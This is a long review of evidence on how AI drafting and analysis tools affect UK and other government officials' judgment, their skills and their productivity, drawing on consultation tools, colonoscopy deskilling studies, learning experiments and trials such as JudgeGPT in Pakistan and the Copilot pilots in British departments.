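Officials anchoring on the list in front of them could explain the rise from 75% to 90%, and the Department for Transport acknowledged that risk. But the tool may simply have produced better lists, since the department had improved it for some of the later consultations. The two tests also used different consultations and different ways of deciding matches, with a model judging them in the first test and people's edits deciding them in the second. Officials also departed from the tool's list in the first live pilot, which had a single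 question. They kept everything on the list and added themes that made up 23% of the final version.

The tool has some advantages in this kind of search. It reads every reply, whereas the department's guidance for manual analysis recommends building the list from 100–200 of them. It also analyses the replies several times in different orders, which produces more varied themes, and then merges them. It looks separately for points that only a few people made but that could matter for policy. If one village sent the only letter about hospital appointments, this tool might be more likely to pick it up than an analyst who stops at reply 200.

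### Departments that use similar models

British departments once expected to share Redbox, the government's own assistant. The UK government announced in *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* that it would stop developing Redbox because companies now offer secure tools such as Microsoft Copilot. According to AlgorithmWatch, the Cabinet Office is moving to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice has a deal to give ChatGPT to 2,500 civil servants. Departments will therefore use several models, but from a few companies.

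Using different models may add less variety than one would expect. Jo and Raghavan cite earlier research, including Wenger and Kenett's *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), as evidence that AI models tend to produce highly similar outputs even when people prompt them independently. Researchers have not settled how strong this tendency is, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines the evidence on open-ended questions.

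AlgorithmWatch gives an example from trade policy. After the Trump administration announced its tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out a formula that reproduced the tariff rates. They found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to "solve" trade deficits, though with a warning that it was very simplistic. AlgorithmWatch concedes that nobody can prove the administration got the formula from a chatbot, but the example shows several products giving the same answer to a question that economists answer in many different ways.

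The tests by Carvão and colleagues suggest the opposite, because Grok described policies quite differently from GPT-5.2 and Claude. Different models may list the same obvious options but describe a policy's purpose differently. The prompts also matter, because if departments share a template for "three costed options", officials may get similar lists from different models. AlgorithmWatch warns that such convergence can look like consensus. Nobody appears to have compared the options that whole departments considered before and after they adopted these tools.

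### Why shared drafts weaken review

Having several reviewers helps partly because they make different mistakes. Suppose five officials each estimate the cost of renewing the bus subsidy, and the department averages their estimates. Each estimate is typically wrong by about £1 million, but some are too high and others too low, so the average should be closer to the truth than a single estimate.

How much closer depends on whether the officials tend to make the same mistakes. If s² is the variance of one official's error, r is the correlation between any two officials' errors and n is the number of officials, the variance of the average's error is:

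s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

As the department adds officials, the second term, (1 − r)/n, gets smaller because their separate mistakes partly cancel out, but the first term, r, stays the same because averaging can't remove a mistake they all share. The table gives the variance as a multiple of s².

| Correlation between errors | 2 officials | 5 officials | 20 officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
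| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

With five officials and no correlation, the variance falls to 0.20s², and the typical error falls from £1 million to about £450,000. If all five read the same AI draft first, and its cost figure pulls their estimates in the same direction, the correlation might rise to 0.6. The variance would then be 0.68s² and the typical error about £820,000, so the five estimates together would be about as accurate as one and a half independent ones. Even with 20 officials who had all read the draft, the typical error would be larger than with two who had not.

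The same reasoning applies to a missing option, although reviewers don't average their opinions about it. If each of five reviewers has an even chance of noticing that the submission omits bookable minibuses, and they think independently, all five will miss the omission about 3% of the time. If the draft directs their attention so similarly that they either all notice it or all miss it, they will miss it half the time, even though the paper will still have five signatures.

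The 0.6 is an illustration, and no study appears to have measured this correlation among officials. Some correlation would exist even without AI, because officials share data, training and often a colleague's draft. A good AI draft could also make each official more accurate. In the example, five officials who share a draft would do as well as five independent ones if the draft reduced the variance of each official's error by about 71%. That is a large reduction, but a draft could achieve it by replacing guesses with the correct figure from the evaluation.

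Departments that use the same tool can also share its errors. If the model underestimates fuel costs, the Treasury official who assesses the bus submission may check its figures against the same model, find that they agree, and mistake this for independent confirmation.

### When officials should agree

Similar answers are sometimes what a government wants. Two people with the same income and rent should receive the same housing benefit, whoever handles their claims. If one official approves a claim and another rejects an identical one, at least one of the decisions is wrong.

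People are not very consistent at sorting consultation replies under an agreed list of themes. The Independent Water Commission received more than 50,000 responses to its review of the water sector in England and Wales. The UK government reported that two groups of experts agreed with each other on only 55% of the responses, while the results from Consult, its consultation tool, matched one or both groups on almost 83%.

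That comparison overstates the tool's performance, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. The *Insights* page of the Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, gives a fairer figure: expert reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 64–69% of responses. This is still higher than 55%, but the reviewers were editing Consult's suggestions rather than starting afresh.

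At least one group matched Consult on 83% of responses. If the figures for the two groups are 64% and 69%, both matched it on about 50% (64 + 69 − 83). Nearly all of the 55% agreement between the groups came from these responses, where both had accepted the tool's suggestion. Two groups working without Consult might have agreed even less often. This strengthens the case that people sort replies inconsistently, but weakens the claim that the tool matched independent human judgment.

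The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) found a similar pattern in a consultation on health and disability benefits, with 125 reviewers. Pairs of reviewers chose identical themes for 65% of responses, and single reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73%. The median review took 19 seconds. Reviewers added 19,047 theme labels and removed 6,498, so they mostly corrected the tool by adding themes it had left out. Their changes moved the common themes by only half a place in the rankings on average, so the briefing would have ranked the most common concerns in much the same way without these changes.

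A consistent tool can still be wrong. If Consult always failed to recognise sarcasm, it would put every sarcastic reply under the wrong theme, and the total would be wrong in one direction. Mistakes by many people are more likely to cancel out in the total, though that doesn't help a benefit claimant, who receives only one decision. But if someone finds a consistent mistake, an official can correct it in every case at once.

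The same tool can therefore be useful for sorting replies and risky for deciding what the themes are. Officials applying a rule should all reach the same answer. In the bus example, whether a village counts as having no other public transport should not depend on who reads the timetable. But when officials search for options, such as ways to help that village, the department gains little from asking five of them instead of one if they all return with the same four ideas.

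A model can also help officials find more options. A team on a tight deadline may stop at the three options it used last year, and a model can list ten more in a minute. The gain may be smaller for officials who know the subject. In the studies that Holzner and colleagues combined, AI help improved the creativity of laypeople by 0.65 standard deviations but made no detectable difference for academics or business people. Those studies used older models, and current ones may help experts more.

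An extra option is worth having even if the model suggests it to everyone. The range narrows when officials use the model's list instead of their own. If the five officials keep their nine options and add the two that only the model suggested, the minister's advisers have 11 to consider. They can then cost all 11 by the same method, and the officials should agree on that method.

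## Do officials lose the skills they need to judge a draft?

Officials need knowledge to add the options a model left out or notice that its cost figure is too high, and they mostly gain that knowledge by writing drafts themselves. If an AI assistant writes the drafts instead, officials may slowly get worse at judging its work. No study appears to have measured this in policy staff. Experiments on students and software engineers show that people often learn less when AI does the thinking for them. The evidence that experienced professionals lose skills they already have is weaker, and the two main studies, both of doctors, had conflicting results.

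### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how people can lose their skills when industrial plants and cockpits are automated. Engineers automate a process because a machine can run it better than a person, but they keep an operator to watch the machine and take over if it fails. The operator then rarely runs the process, so their skills fade. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new level of output smoothly, with few actions. After years of only watching, the same person may overshoot and correct back and forth like a beginner. Operators also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

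Bainbridge made a similar argument about knowledge. People recall what they use often, and they build a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would lack those skills.

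If engineers installed a computer because human judgment was not good enough, the operator has no good standard for deciding which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge called checking them an "impossible task". She also pointed out that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

If the deputy director who clears the bus submission wrote such papers for ten years, that experience makes it easier to notice that a cost estimate includes money councils would have spent anyway. A successor who has only ever edited AI drafts may not think to ask. The comparison with a plant has limits, since an official can spend an afternoon with the evaluation or phone a colleague, while an operator may have only seconds. But the official has to notice a faulty briefing without the kind of alarm that usually alerts an operator to a failing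 plant.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The deputy director could lose a skill, while a junior official might never acquire it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) gives a way to describe both as a change in what a person can do without the tool, ΔK = K₁ − K₀, where K₀ is their ability at the start and K₁ is their ability after a period of use. Fan separates this from Y, the quality of the work the person produces with the tool.

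Suppose, with invented numbers, that two junior officials each score 40 out of 100 on a test of reviewing submissions without AI. One then writes submissions by hand for a year and scores 70. The other uses an AI drafting assistant, hands in better submissions all year, and scores 55. A manager who looked only at the second official's progress would see an improvement and miss that the official could have gained another 15 points. If the deputy director's score fell from 85 to 75 over the same year, a before-and-after test would show the loss, but detecting a skill that someone never acquired takes a comparison with similar people who worked without the tool.

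Junior officials learn a lot by writing first drafts. Someone who reads several hundred consultation replies on rural buses finds out which complaints recur and which come from a single campaign. Someone who builds a cost estimate finds out which figures are guesses. A senior colleague then crosses out a paragraph and explains why, which is the kind of feedback Bainbridge thought people needed. If a model wrote the paragraph, the colleague is correcting a choice the junior official never made.

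### Doctors who worked without AI again

The best-known evidence on losing a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer, on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5).

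Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign anyone to use AI, so something else that changed between the two periods could have caused the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the published objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Two other measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, though a study of this size could easily miss a real fall. The fall in the main measure remained when the researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones.

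A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI software. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

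| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. They still seemed to do better without it afterwards than they had at the start, but the three who had found polyps least often at the start did very few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Adjusting for which doctor did each examination removed nearly all of that later gain.

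The lasting change for the experienced doctors was between a fall of about 5 points and a rise of about 3, according to a simple calculation from the counts. A permanent loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, though the calculation ignores differences between individual doctors, and the two studies counted different growths. The software also made no detectable difference to the experienced doctors' results while they had it, so they may never have depended on it.

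Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the findings may also disagree because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other examinations during the months in which their unaided results got worse, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish effect may therefore be temporary. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that Budzyń and colleagues thought regular use could make doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without AI. A doctor could recover from such a lapse in effort much faster than from a loss of knowledge.

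Most officials with an AI drafting assistant would be in the Polish doctors' position, using it for most papers but working without it on a few, perhaps because the material is too sensitive to upload. Even a temporary lapse in skill could then affect the most important papers.

Spotting a polyp also takes quick recognition, whereas reviewing a submission depends more on knowledge. Accounting is closer to reviewing in that respect, and Rinta-Kahila described to Lenharo a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than ten years. When they no longer had the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Nobody had tested them during those years, so it isn't known when they lost the skills.

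### Learning with AI and without it

The experiments on learning are stronger evidence, because researchers decided at random who would have AI. In one that Lenharo describes, Anthropic had 52 software engineers do a basic coding task. All could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. They did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the part of the quiz most like reviewing a draft. According to Fan, they hadn't finished the task significantly faster.

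The effect on skill depends heavily on how the tool helps. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues that Fan summarises, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm to exam scores.

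Contractor and Reyes found that AI can help people learn. Among 211 people who took supervised tests, those with access to an assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it. Similarly, in trials with 1,222 participants, Liu and colleagues found that the harm was mainly to people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. People in both studies chose how to use the tool, so keener learners may simply have been more likely to ask for explanations.

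In an essay experiment with 117 people, also in Fan's review, ChatGPT improved the essays but made no detectable difference to what the writers learned about the subject. Barcaui's study had 120 participants and included a surprise test 45 days after they studied. Those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

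Some recent studies give weaker evidence of harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) tested people on the content of a problem-solving task soon after they finished it, and found no sign that using AI had harmed them. Less-educated participants even did slightly better. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked AI for help with logic puzzles did worse after they lost access to it, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

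All of these participants were learning something new, as a junior official is. An official who has run the bus subsidy for six years mostly uses what they already know, so the results are weak evidence about that person until they move to a new team. Civil servants often change posts, and they may then have to learn an unfamiliar subject from AI summaries while already approving other people's papers on it.

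### What public servants report

For *The future of Generative AI in policy work*, Hart, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 37 senior public servants from 22 Australian government bodies between November 2024 and January 2025. The interviews suggested that experienced staff were increasingly using AI to take minutes and write first drafts of briefs instead of relying on juniors, who had often done this work and learned from it. Juniors who no longer do it miss both the practice and the chance to watch how colleagues handle a difficult meeting.

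Many interviewees also expected their organisations to rely less on people and more on AI tools for institutional memory. In the bus team, the archive may show that ministers rejected taxi vouchers six years ago, while only a long-serving official remembers that the real objection came from one council leader who has since retired. A tool that searches the archive would find the rejection but not the reason, and might lead a drafter to drop an option that is now workable. Shorey (2025) likewise warns in *AI and Government Workers* that AI tools can erode institutional knowledge in American state and local government.

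One of the Australian interviewees feared "learned helplessness" among staff without strong analytical skills. Another described the risk that officials defer to a tool because "maybe it knows something that I don't". These worries are informed, because Hart and colleagues chose people who knew about AI in government, partly through referrals. But the researchers spoke to senior staff about what might happen to junior ones, and did not test anyone's skills.

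Surveys have a similar weakness. Knowledge workers surveyed by Microsoft Research in 2025 reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used AI. In a 2026 survey of American health workers that Lenharo cites, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. But people are poor judges of such effects, just as the analysts in the farming study were poor judges of the agent's influence. People can also think less hard about a task without losing the ability to do it. Someone who uses a calculator for long division may still be able to do it by hand, and only a test without the calculator would show whether they can.

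### Which skills does a reviewer still need?

Some skills may stop mattering. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, "they don't need to open the belly", because newer techniques can deal with many of the complications (reported in Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). Officials could probably lose the ability to cut five pages to two, or to write in the house style, without becoming worse reviewers.

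AI is also better than experts at some of the work they would be checking. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of the 302 they were tested on. A doctor who overruled the model on instinct would usually make the diagnosis worse, even if the hospital had carefully preserved that doctor's skills.

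But Chehade's colleagues could do without open surgery because something else dealt with the complications. The equivalent for a briefing would be a second tool that reliably finds missing options and unjustified assumptions. Epoch AI's finding that models preferred their own output to better human work suggests that departments can't yet count on one. Until they can, a reviewer needs to know what evidence exists, what a cost figure should include and what the minister cares about. Having the rules to hand wasn't enough for the online workers who checked greenhouse gas figures, and an official who has read the Green Book but never built a cost estimate may likewise miss the errors in one.

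AI tools might also teach these skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies. They studied only six doctors, using existing records, so the difference could easily be due to the individual doctors. The inexperienced Norwegians kept no clear gain. Fan's review includes better evidence, a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures.

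In that trial the AI commented on a person's work, whereas an official using an AI drafting assistant reviews the AI's work. An official could review ten AI drafts in the time it takes to write one, but practice helps much less without feedback, and nobody tells an official which errors they missed in a draft that went to the minister. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study that followed people over several weeks as they judged claims with help from AI. They did better while they had the help, but showed no detectable improvement in judging claims before they received it. Their accuracy on new claims immediately after using AI got worse from week to week. This discouraging result is the closest to the skill of checking a draft, although the participants were not reviewing briefings.

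The third defence of these tools is that officials can spend the time they save on harder analysis. Many of the people Hart and colleagues interviewed hoped for this. A junior official who spends a free morning riding the buses, or working out why passenger figures fell, may well learn more than they would by polishing a summary, and would then be better able to review one. The benefit depends on whether the department leaves the morning free or asks for another submission, and the interviews don't show which happens.

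Harder analysis may also depend on the routine work the tool has taken over. Bainbridge argued that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. Operators who ran plants manually came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Reading consultation replies gives an official a similar feel for an issue, and someone who has seen only the list of themes may struggle to judge how angry the villages would be about losing a route. One Australian interviewee said a job with no routine work could be much more psychologically demanding.

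### How long would a study have to run?

A study lasting a month or two could show that officials learn less about one new subject when AI writes their drafts, since Barcaui found such an effect after 45 days. A wider loss of skill would take longer to detect, but no study of policy staff has established how long, so any figure is an estimate.

One year is a reasonable minimum for a study of experienced officials, and two would be better, because much policy work follows a yearly cycle. An official who estimates the cost of the bus subsidy every winter goes most of a year without practising that task even if they never use AI, so researchers running a six-month study could mistake ordinary forgetting for an effect of the tool. In two years, officials would do each yearly task twice. For new recruits, two to three years seems more realistic, because the study should continue until they start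 to review other people's drafts. In a shorter study, researchers could measure how well recruits write but would have to guess how well they will review.

The number of documents is another constraint. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 1,376 examinations in each phase to detect a change from 30% to 35%. Each doctor aimed to do 100 per phase, and the trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025. An official who writes two submissions a month would need more than four years to write 100. A department would therefore have to include many officials or give them extra test documents to review without AI, and it would still have to wait as long for a skill to fade.

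Officials also get better or worse at judging drafts over two years for other reasons, so some of them would have to keep working without the assistant for comparison. Because the assistant would change several times in that period, the study would measure the effect of relying on such tools in general and would provide little evidence about any one model.

Even the skills officials start with are becoming harder to measure. Coursework already accounts for about one in eight conversations on a major AI assistant, according to Fan. Many recruits will have written their university essays with a chatbot, and a test on their first day at work cannot measure the skills they would have had without it.

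## What have trials in courts and government offices found?

In trials at courts and government offices, staff with AI tools sometimes got more work done and usually liked the tools, but there is little evidence on whether their judgment got better or worse. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, courts where more judges had an AI assistant resolved more cases. In Colorado, an assistant that staff rated highly made no detectable difference to their speed or the quality of their work. The best-known British trial had no comparison group.

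The participants in these trials did their own jobs or similar tasks, which is an advantage over most of the experiments on judgment and skills. But real work rarely has known correct answers. Researchers can count the cases a judge closes, but not easily how many the judge decided correctly, so they have to use indirect measures.

### More cases resolved in Pakistan

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested JudgeGPT, an assistant they had built with Pakistan's judiciary for its trial courts. Like Redbox, it combines a language model (from OpenAI's GPT-4 family) with document search, here over about 129,000 court opinions and laws. Its answers cite the passages in footnotes that the judge can open. Judges can use it for research, summaries, translation, and drafting orders and opinions.

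The 1,559 judges, all volunteers, came from 118 district courts and made up about half of the country's trial judges. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The table shows how much more the two groups with access to JudgeGPT used it than the control group, which had no access.

| Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
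| 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in a judge's work | 56 | 212 |
| 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | 10 | 25 |
| 182 | No | Technology and law in general | – | – |

Court records count resolved cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers could not compare the three groups directly. Instead, they calculated the share of judges in each district who had received JudgeGPT and the targeted course in March 2024, and measured the change in resolved cases by the end of that year. Courts in a district with the median share, about 20%, resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year than they would have with no such judges. That is 6.3% of the average district's total. Judges with JudgeGPT did not report working longer hours.

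The increase is surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced all of it, each of them must have resolved about 36 more cases a month than the average of 115, or almost a third more. Yet judges who took the targeted course sent JudgeGPT only about 22 prompts a month over the first 40 weeks. One prompt can produce a template that a judge reuses in many cases, so the tool could explain the whole increase, but it may not.

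The training course may explain some of this result, because the other two groups did not start their course until February 2025. The figures on cases therefore can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the training. A district's share may also depend on how many of its judges volunteered, which the researchers did not control. This is less of a concern because districts with different shares looked similar before the trial.

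### Why appeals are a poor measure of judgment

Judges who close cases faster may decide them less carefully. To check, Mehmood and colleagues counted appeals heard by a different judge in the same court system. Where 20% of judges had JudgeGPT and the targeted course, there were about 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, a fall of less than 1%. The fall was not statistically significant under the strictest corrections, so it is safest to conclude that appeals did not noticeably increase.

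Whether a decision is appealed depends partly on who lost. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may accept a wrong ruling, while a company with a lot of money at stake may challenge a correct one. If JudgeGPT helps a judge write a clear and confident opinion, the loser may be less likely to appeal, whether or not the judge was right.

The appeal rate also depends on the mix of cases. In a hypothetical court, 20 of the 1,000 cases resolved in a year lead to appeals. The next year, the court uses the time it has saved to resolve another 63 simple, uncontested claims. If there are still 20 appeals, the rate falls to 18.8 per 1,000, although no decision has improved. Even with 21 appeals, it falls to 19.8. A slightly lower appeal rate could therefore hide slightly worse decisions in the difficult cases.

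The court records ended about nine months after the first judges received JudgeGPT, and higher courts in Pakistan often take years to hear an appeal, so the researchers could not yet see how often higher courts reversed the decisions. Reversals would be better evidence of mistakes. They would still not reveal mistakes that the appeal judges also made, which could be more common if both courts use the same tool.

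Mehmood and colleagues also collected about 4,000 opinions that judges wrote before and after the trial began. The later opinions of judges with JudgeGPT contained more text that Pangram classified as AI-generated, but their length, readability and number of legal arguments did not clearly change. A GPT model compared earlier and later opinions by the same judge. It picked the later one as better in about 59% of comparisons for judges who took the targeted course, and in 42% for the control group.

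Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample of these comparisons. Their combined assessment matched the model's choice 71% of the time, and they agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the model seems to measure something lawyers recognise as quality. But JudgeGPT runs on related models, and Epoch AI found that models rate their own output above better human work, so the comparison may favour opinions that JudgeGPT helped to write. The judges also supplied the opinions themselves, as part of the course, and may have picked their better ones.

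The trial found little change in bias, measured by scoring the opinions for language that was hostile to women or favoured Islam. A judge can treat women unfairly without writing anything hostile about them, so these scores are weaker evidence about bias in the decisions than in the language. The trial also could not detect whether JudgeGPT changed a verdict, because that would require judges with and without it to decide the same case.

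### What the targeted training changed

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks. In the assignments, judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and checked its output against the sources. They later sent about eight times as many prompts as judges who had JudgeGPT but took only the general course. Judges were assigned to the courses at random, so this is good evidence that the practical training increased use.

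The course also led judges to use a larger share of their prompts to ask JudgeGPT to improve or summarise text, and a smaller share to ask open legal questions not tied to a particular law or precedent. The lecturers had warned that such questions were especially likely to produce invented answers. For the bus team, a similar change would be asking an AI drafting assistant to shorten the evaluation rather than asking it what usually happens when a government ends a bus subsidy.

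Even if open questions make up a smaller share of judges' prompts after training, their total number can rise. Judges who took the targeted course sent so many more prompts that the share would have had to fall by nearly nine-tenths for the total number of open questions to go down. Training may therefore make each use of a tool safer but increase the number of risky uses.

Nearly 60% of all prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a law. About a fifth asked JudgeGPT to carry out something the judge had apparently already decided. In roughly another fifth, the judge left the substance to JudgeGPT, for example by asking what the right decision was or requesting an opinion with little guidance. The logs don't record what judges did with these answers. Some may have copied them into a ruling, while others may have wanted an argument to test their own view against.

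### Two comparisons in Colorado

The result of a trial can depend heavily on what researchers compare the tool with. In American states, officials called adjudicators decide who receives unemployment benefits. If a worker and a former employer give different accounts of why a job ended, the adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built an assistant for Colorado's labour department that suggests topics for these questions and drafts them. Adjudicators can edit or delete the drafts, or add their own questions.

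Eight adjudicators tried the assistant on 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each adjudicator alternated between weeks with the assistant and weeks without it. Four adjudicators worked on each claim, two with the assistant and two without, and they produced 788 drafts. Six quality reviewers and managers then compared sets of questions for the same claim 1,598 times, without knowing whether a person or the model had written them.

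All eight adjudicators found the assistant useful, and six said they would use it regularly, although only half thought it saved time. On average, they finished a draft four seconds faster with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The assisted drafts were slightly longer, with an average of 4.3 questions instead of 3.8, but the reviewers showed no clear preference for them.

The assistant did much better against the questions the department had originally sent. Reviewers preferred questions from the model alone in 54% of cases and the originals in 31%. With only 90 comparisons, even this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but a result like this might persuade a department to buy a tool.

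However, reviewers also preferred the questions adjudicators wrote without AI, choosing them in 56% of comparisons and those in the historical records in 26%. Magesh and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The department had chosen the participants, who may have been better than average. They had no backlog to clear. And they may have taken more care because they knew they were in a trial (the Hawthorne effect). Any of these could make an AI drafting assistant look good in a trial that compares its users only with past work.

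The trial had only eight participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The assistant also used a small model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, because the claims data could not leave the department's systems. A current model might help more. But departments with sensitive files may face the same restriction, so a trial of the best commercial model wouldn't necessarily show how much an assistant would help their staff.

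### What the adjudicators' edits can show

The adjudicators used the model's first draft without changes 22% of the time and discarded it almost entirely 1% of the time. Reviewers preferred the edited drafts to the model's own. Magesh and colleagues found no evidence of over-reliance or under-reliance.

The edits show that adjudicators took an active part and improved the drafts on average, but they don't show how many problems the adjudicators missed. An adjudicator might correct the wording of three questions without noticing that the draft has no question about unpaid overtime, which could have been the reason the worker quit. The researchers did not deliberately put faults in the drafts, whereas the caseworker experiment used suggestions that experts knew to be wrong. An unedited draft is also hard to interpret, since it may have needed no changes.

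The assistant may have reduced the differences between adjudicators. Two of them, whose unaided drafts had been worse than their colleagues', said it often helped them find new topics. When they used it, they asked roughly one more question per claim, and reviewers strongly preferred these drafts to their unaided ones. Their drafts were also no longer worse than their colleagues'.

That would benefit claimants, whose payments should not depend on who handles their case. But the finding rests on two people, and the researchers grouped them by their opinion of the tool, not by experience or past performance. It also concerns the questions, not the decisions. The trial did not measure how many rounds of questions a claim needed, who received benefits or how many people appealed.

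### Britain's 26 minutes a day

From October to December 2024, 20,000 British officials tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds an AI drafting assistant to programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, based on 7,115 survey responses. Users chose from time ranges between "none or less than 5 minutes" and "more than an hour", and the evaluators averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes.

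There was no control group, so the estimate depends on how well users could judge how long their work would have taken without Copilot. This is hard to judge, as shown by the Colorado adjudicators, half of whom thought they had saved time. People who liked Copilot may also have been more likely to answer the survey. The evaluators could not establish how staff had used the time they saved.

Policy teams reported that Copilot had trouble with nuance and with sources that contained several contrasting opinions. This matters for briefings because consultation replies are full of such opinions. But the trial did not test whether Copilot's summaries misrepresented those opinions, or whether officials noticed when they did.

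Two departments later published more careful evaluations. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) analysed diaries from 300 of its 1,000 licence holders. It counted time spent on a task as lost if the person did not use Copilot's output, or did the task only because they had Copilot. For example, if an official spent ten minutes generating a picture and then left it out of the submission, those ten minutes counted as lost.

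By this measure, Copilot saved the most time on written tasks, while scheduling and making images took longer with it. The department found no evidence that the time savings raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot noticed no improvement. Thomas and Woolgar (2025), in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*, added that people in policy and legal roles may find Copilot less useful than others do.

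The department also watched staff do short tasks, such as summarising information and drafting a report. An analyst scored the results for accuracy and quality without knowing who had used Copilot. This is a much better test than asking people whether their work has improved. But only six people used Copilot and five worked without it, so the test could have detected only a very large difference. Users reported that Copilot's output included invented information, and they did not check the output consistently. We can't tell from their reports how many errors got through, because people report only the errors they notice.

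The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey responses from 1,716 users and 2,535 colleagues without a licence, adjusting for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and attitudes to AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. Users also rated the quality of their work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale.

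These estimates are better than the 26-minute figure but still uncertain. Licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and the department had no measurements from before the trial. All its measurements were self-reported, and officials who say their work has improved may be no better than the analysts in the farming study at telling how a tool has affected their judgment.

The British evidence on training is also weaker than the Pakistani evidence. At the trade department, people who spent at least two hours teaching themselves to use Copilot were more satisfied with it, while attending departmental sessions mostly made no clear difference. But people who already liked Copilot may have spent longer exploring it. Some users at the pensions department wanted sessions for people in similar roles, which is closer to what the Pakistani judges received.

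Ministers have continued to cite the original figure. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) covered the trade department's finding on productivity in September 2025. That December, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan answered a parliamentary question about the merits of AI in public services by saying that tools like Copilot "save an average of 26 minutes per person per day" (Narayan, *Public Sector*, 2025). The answer did not mention the missing control group.

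### Documents and data at the Central Bank of Ireland

The same kind of AI tool can help with one task and hinder another. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context*, tested this with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland, which also regulates insurers. They published their plan in advance. Everyone first did a shorter task without AI, and the researchers then randomly chose who would use a tool built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for the main task. In that task, some participants answered questions about an insurer's financial report, and others analysed a large insurance dataset.

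| Task | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Quality (out of 4) | 1.89 | 2.21 |
| Documents | Time | 50 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Data | Score (out of 40) | 36.5 | 32.3 |
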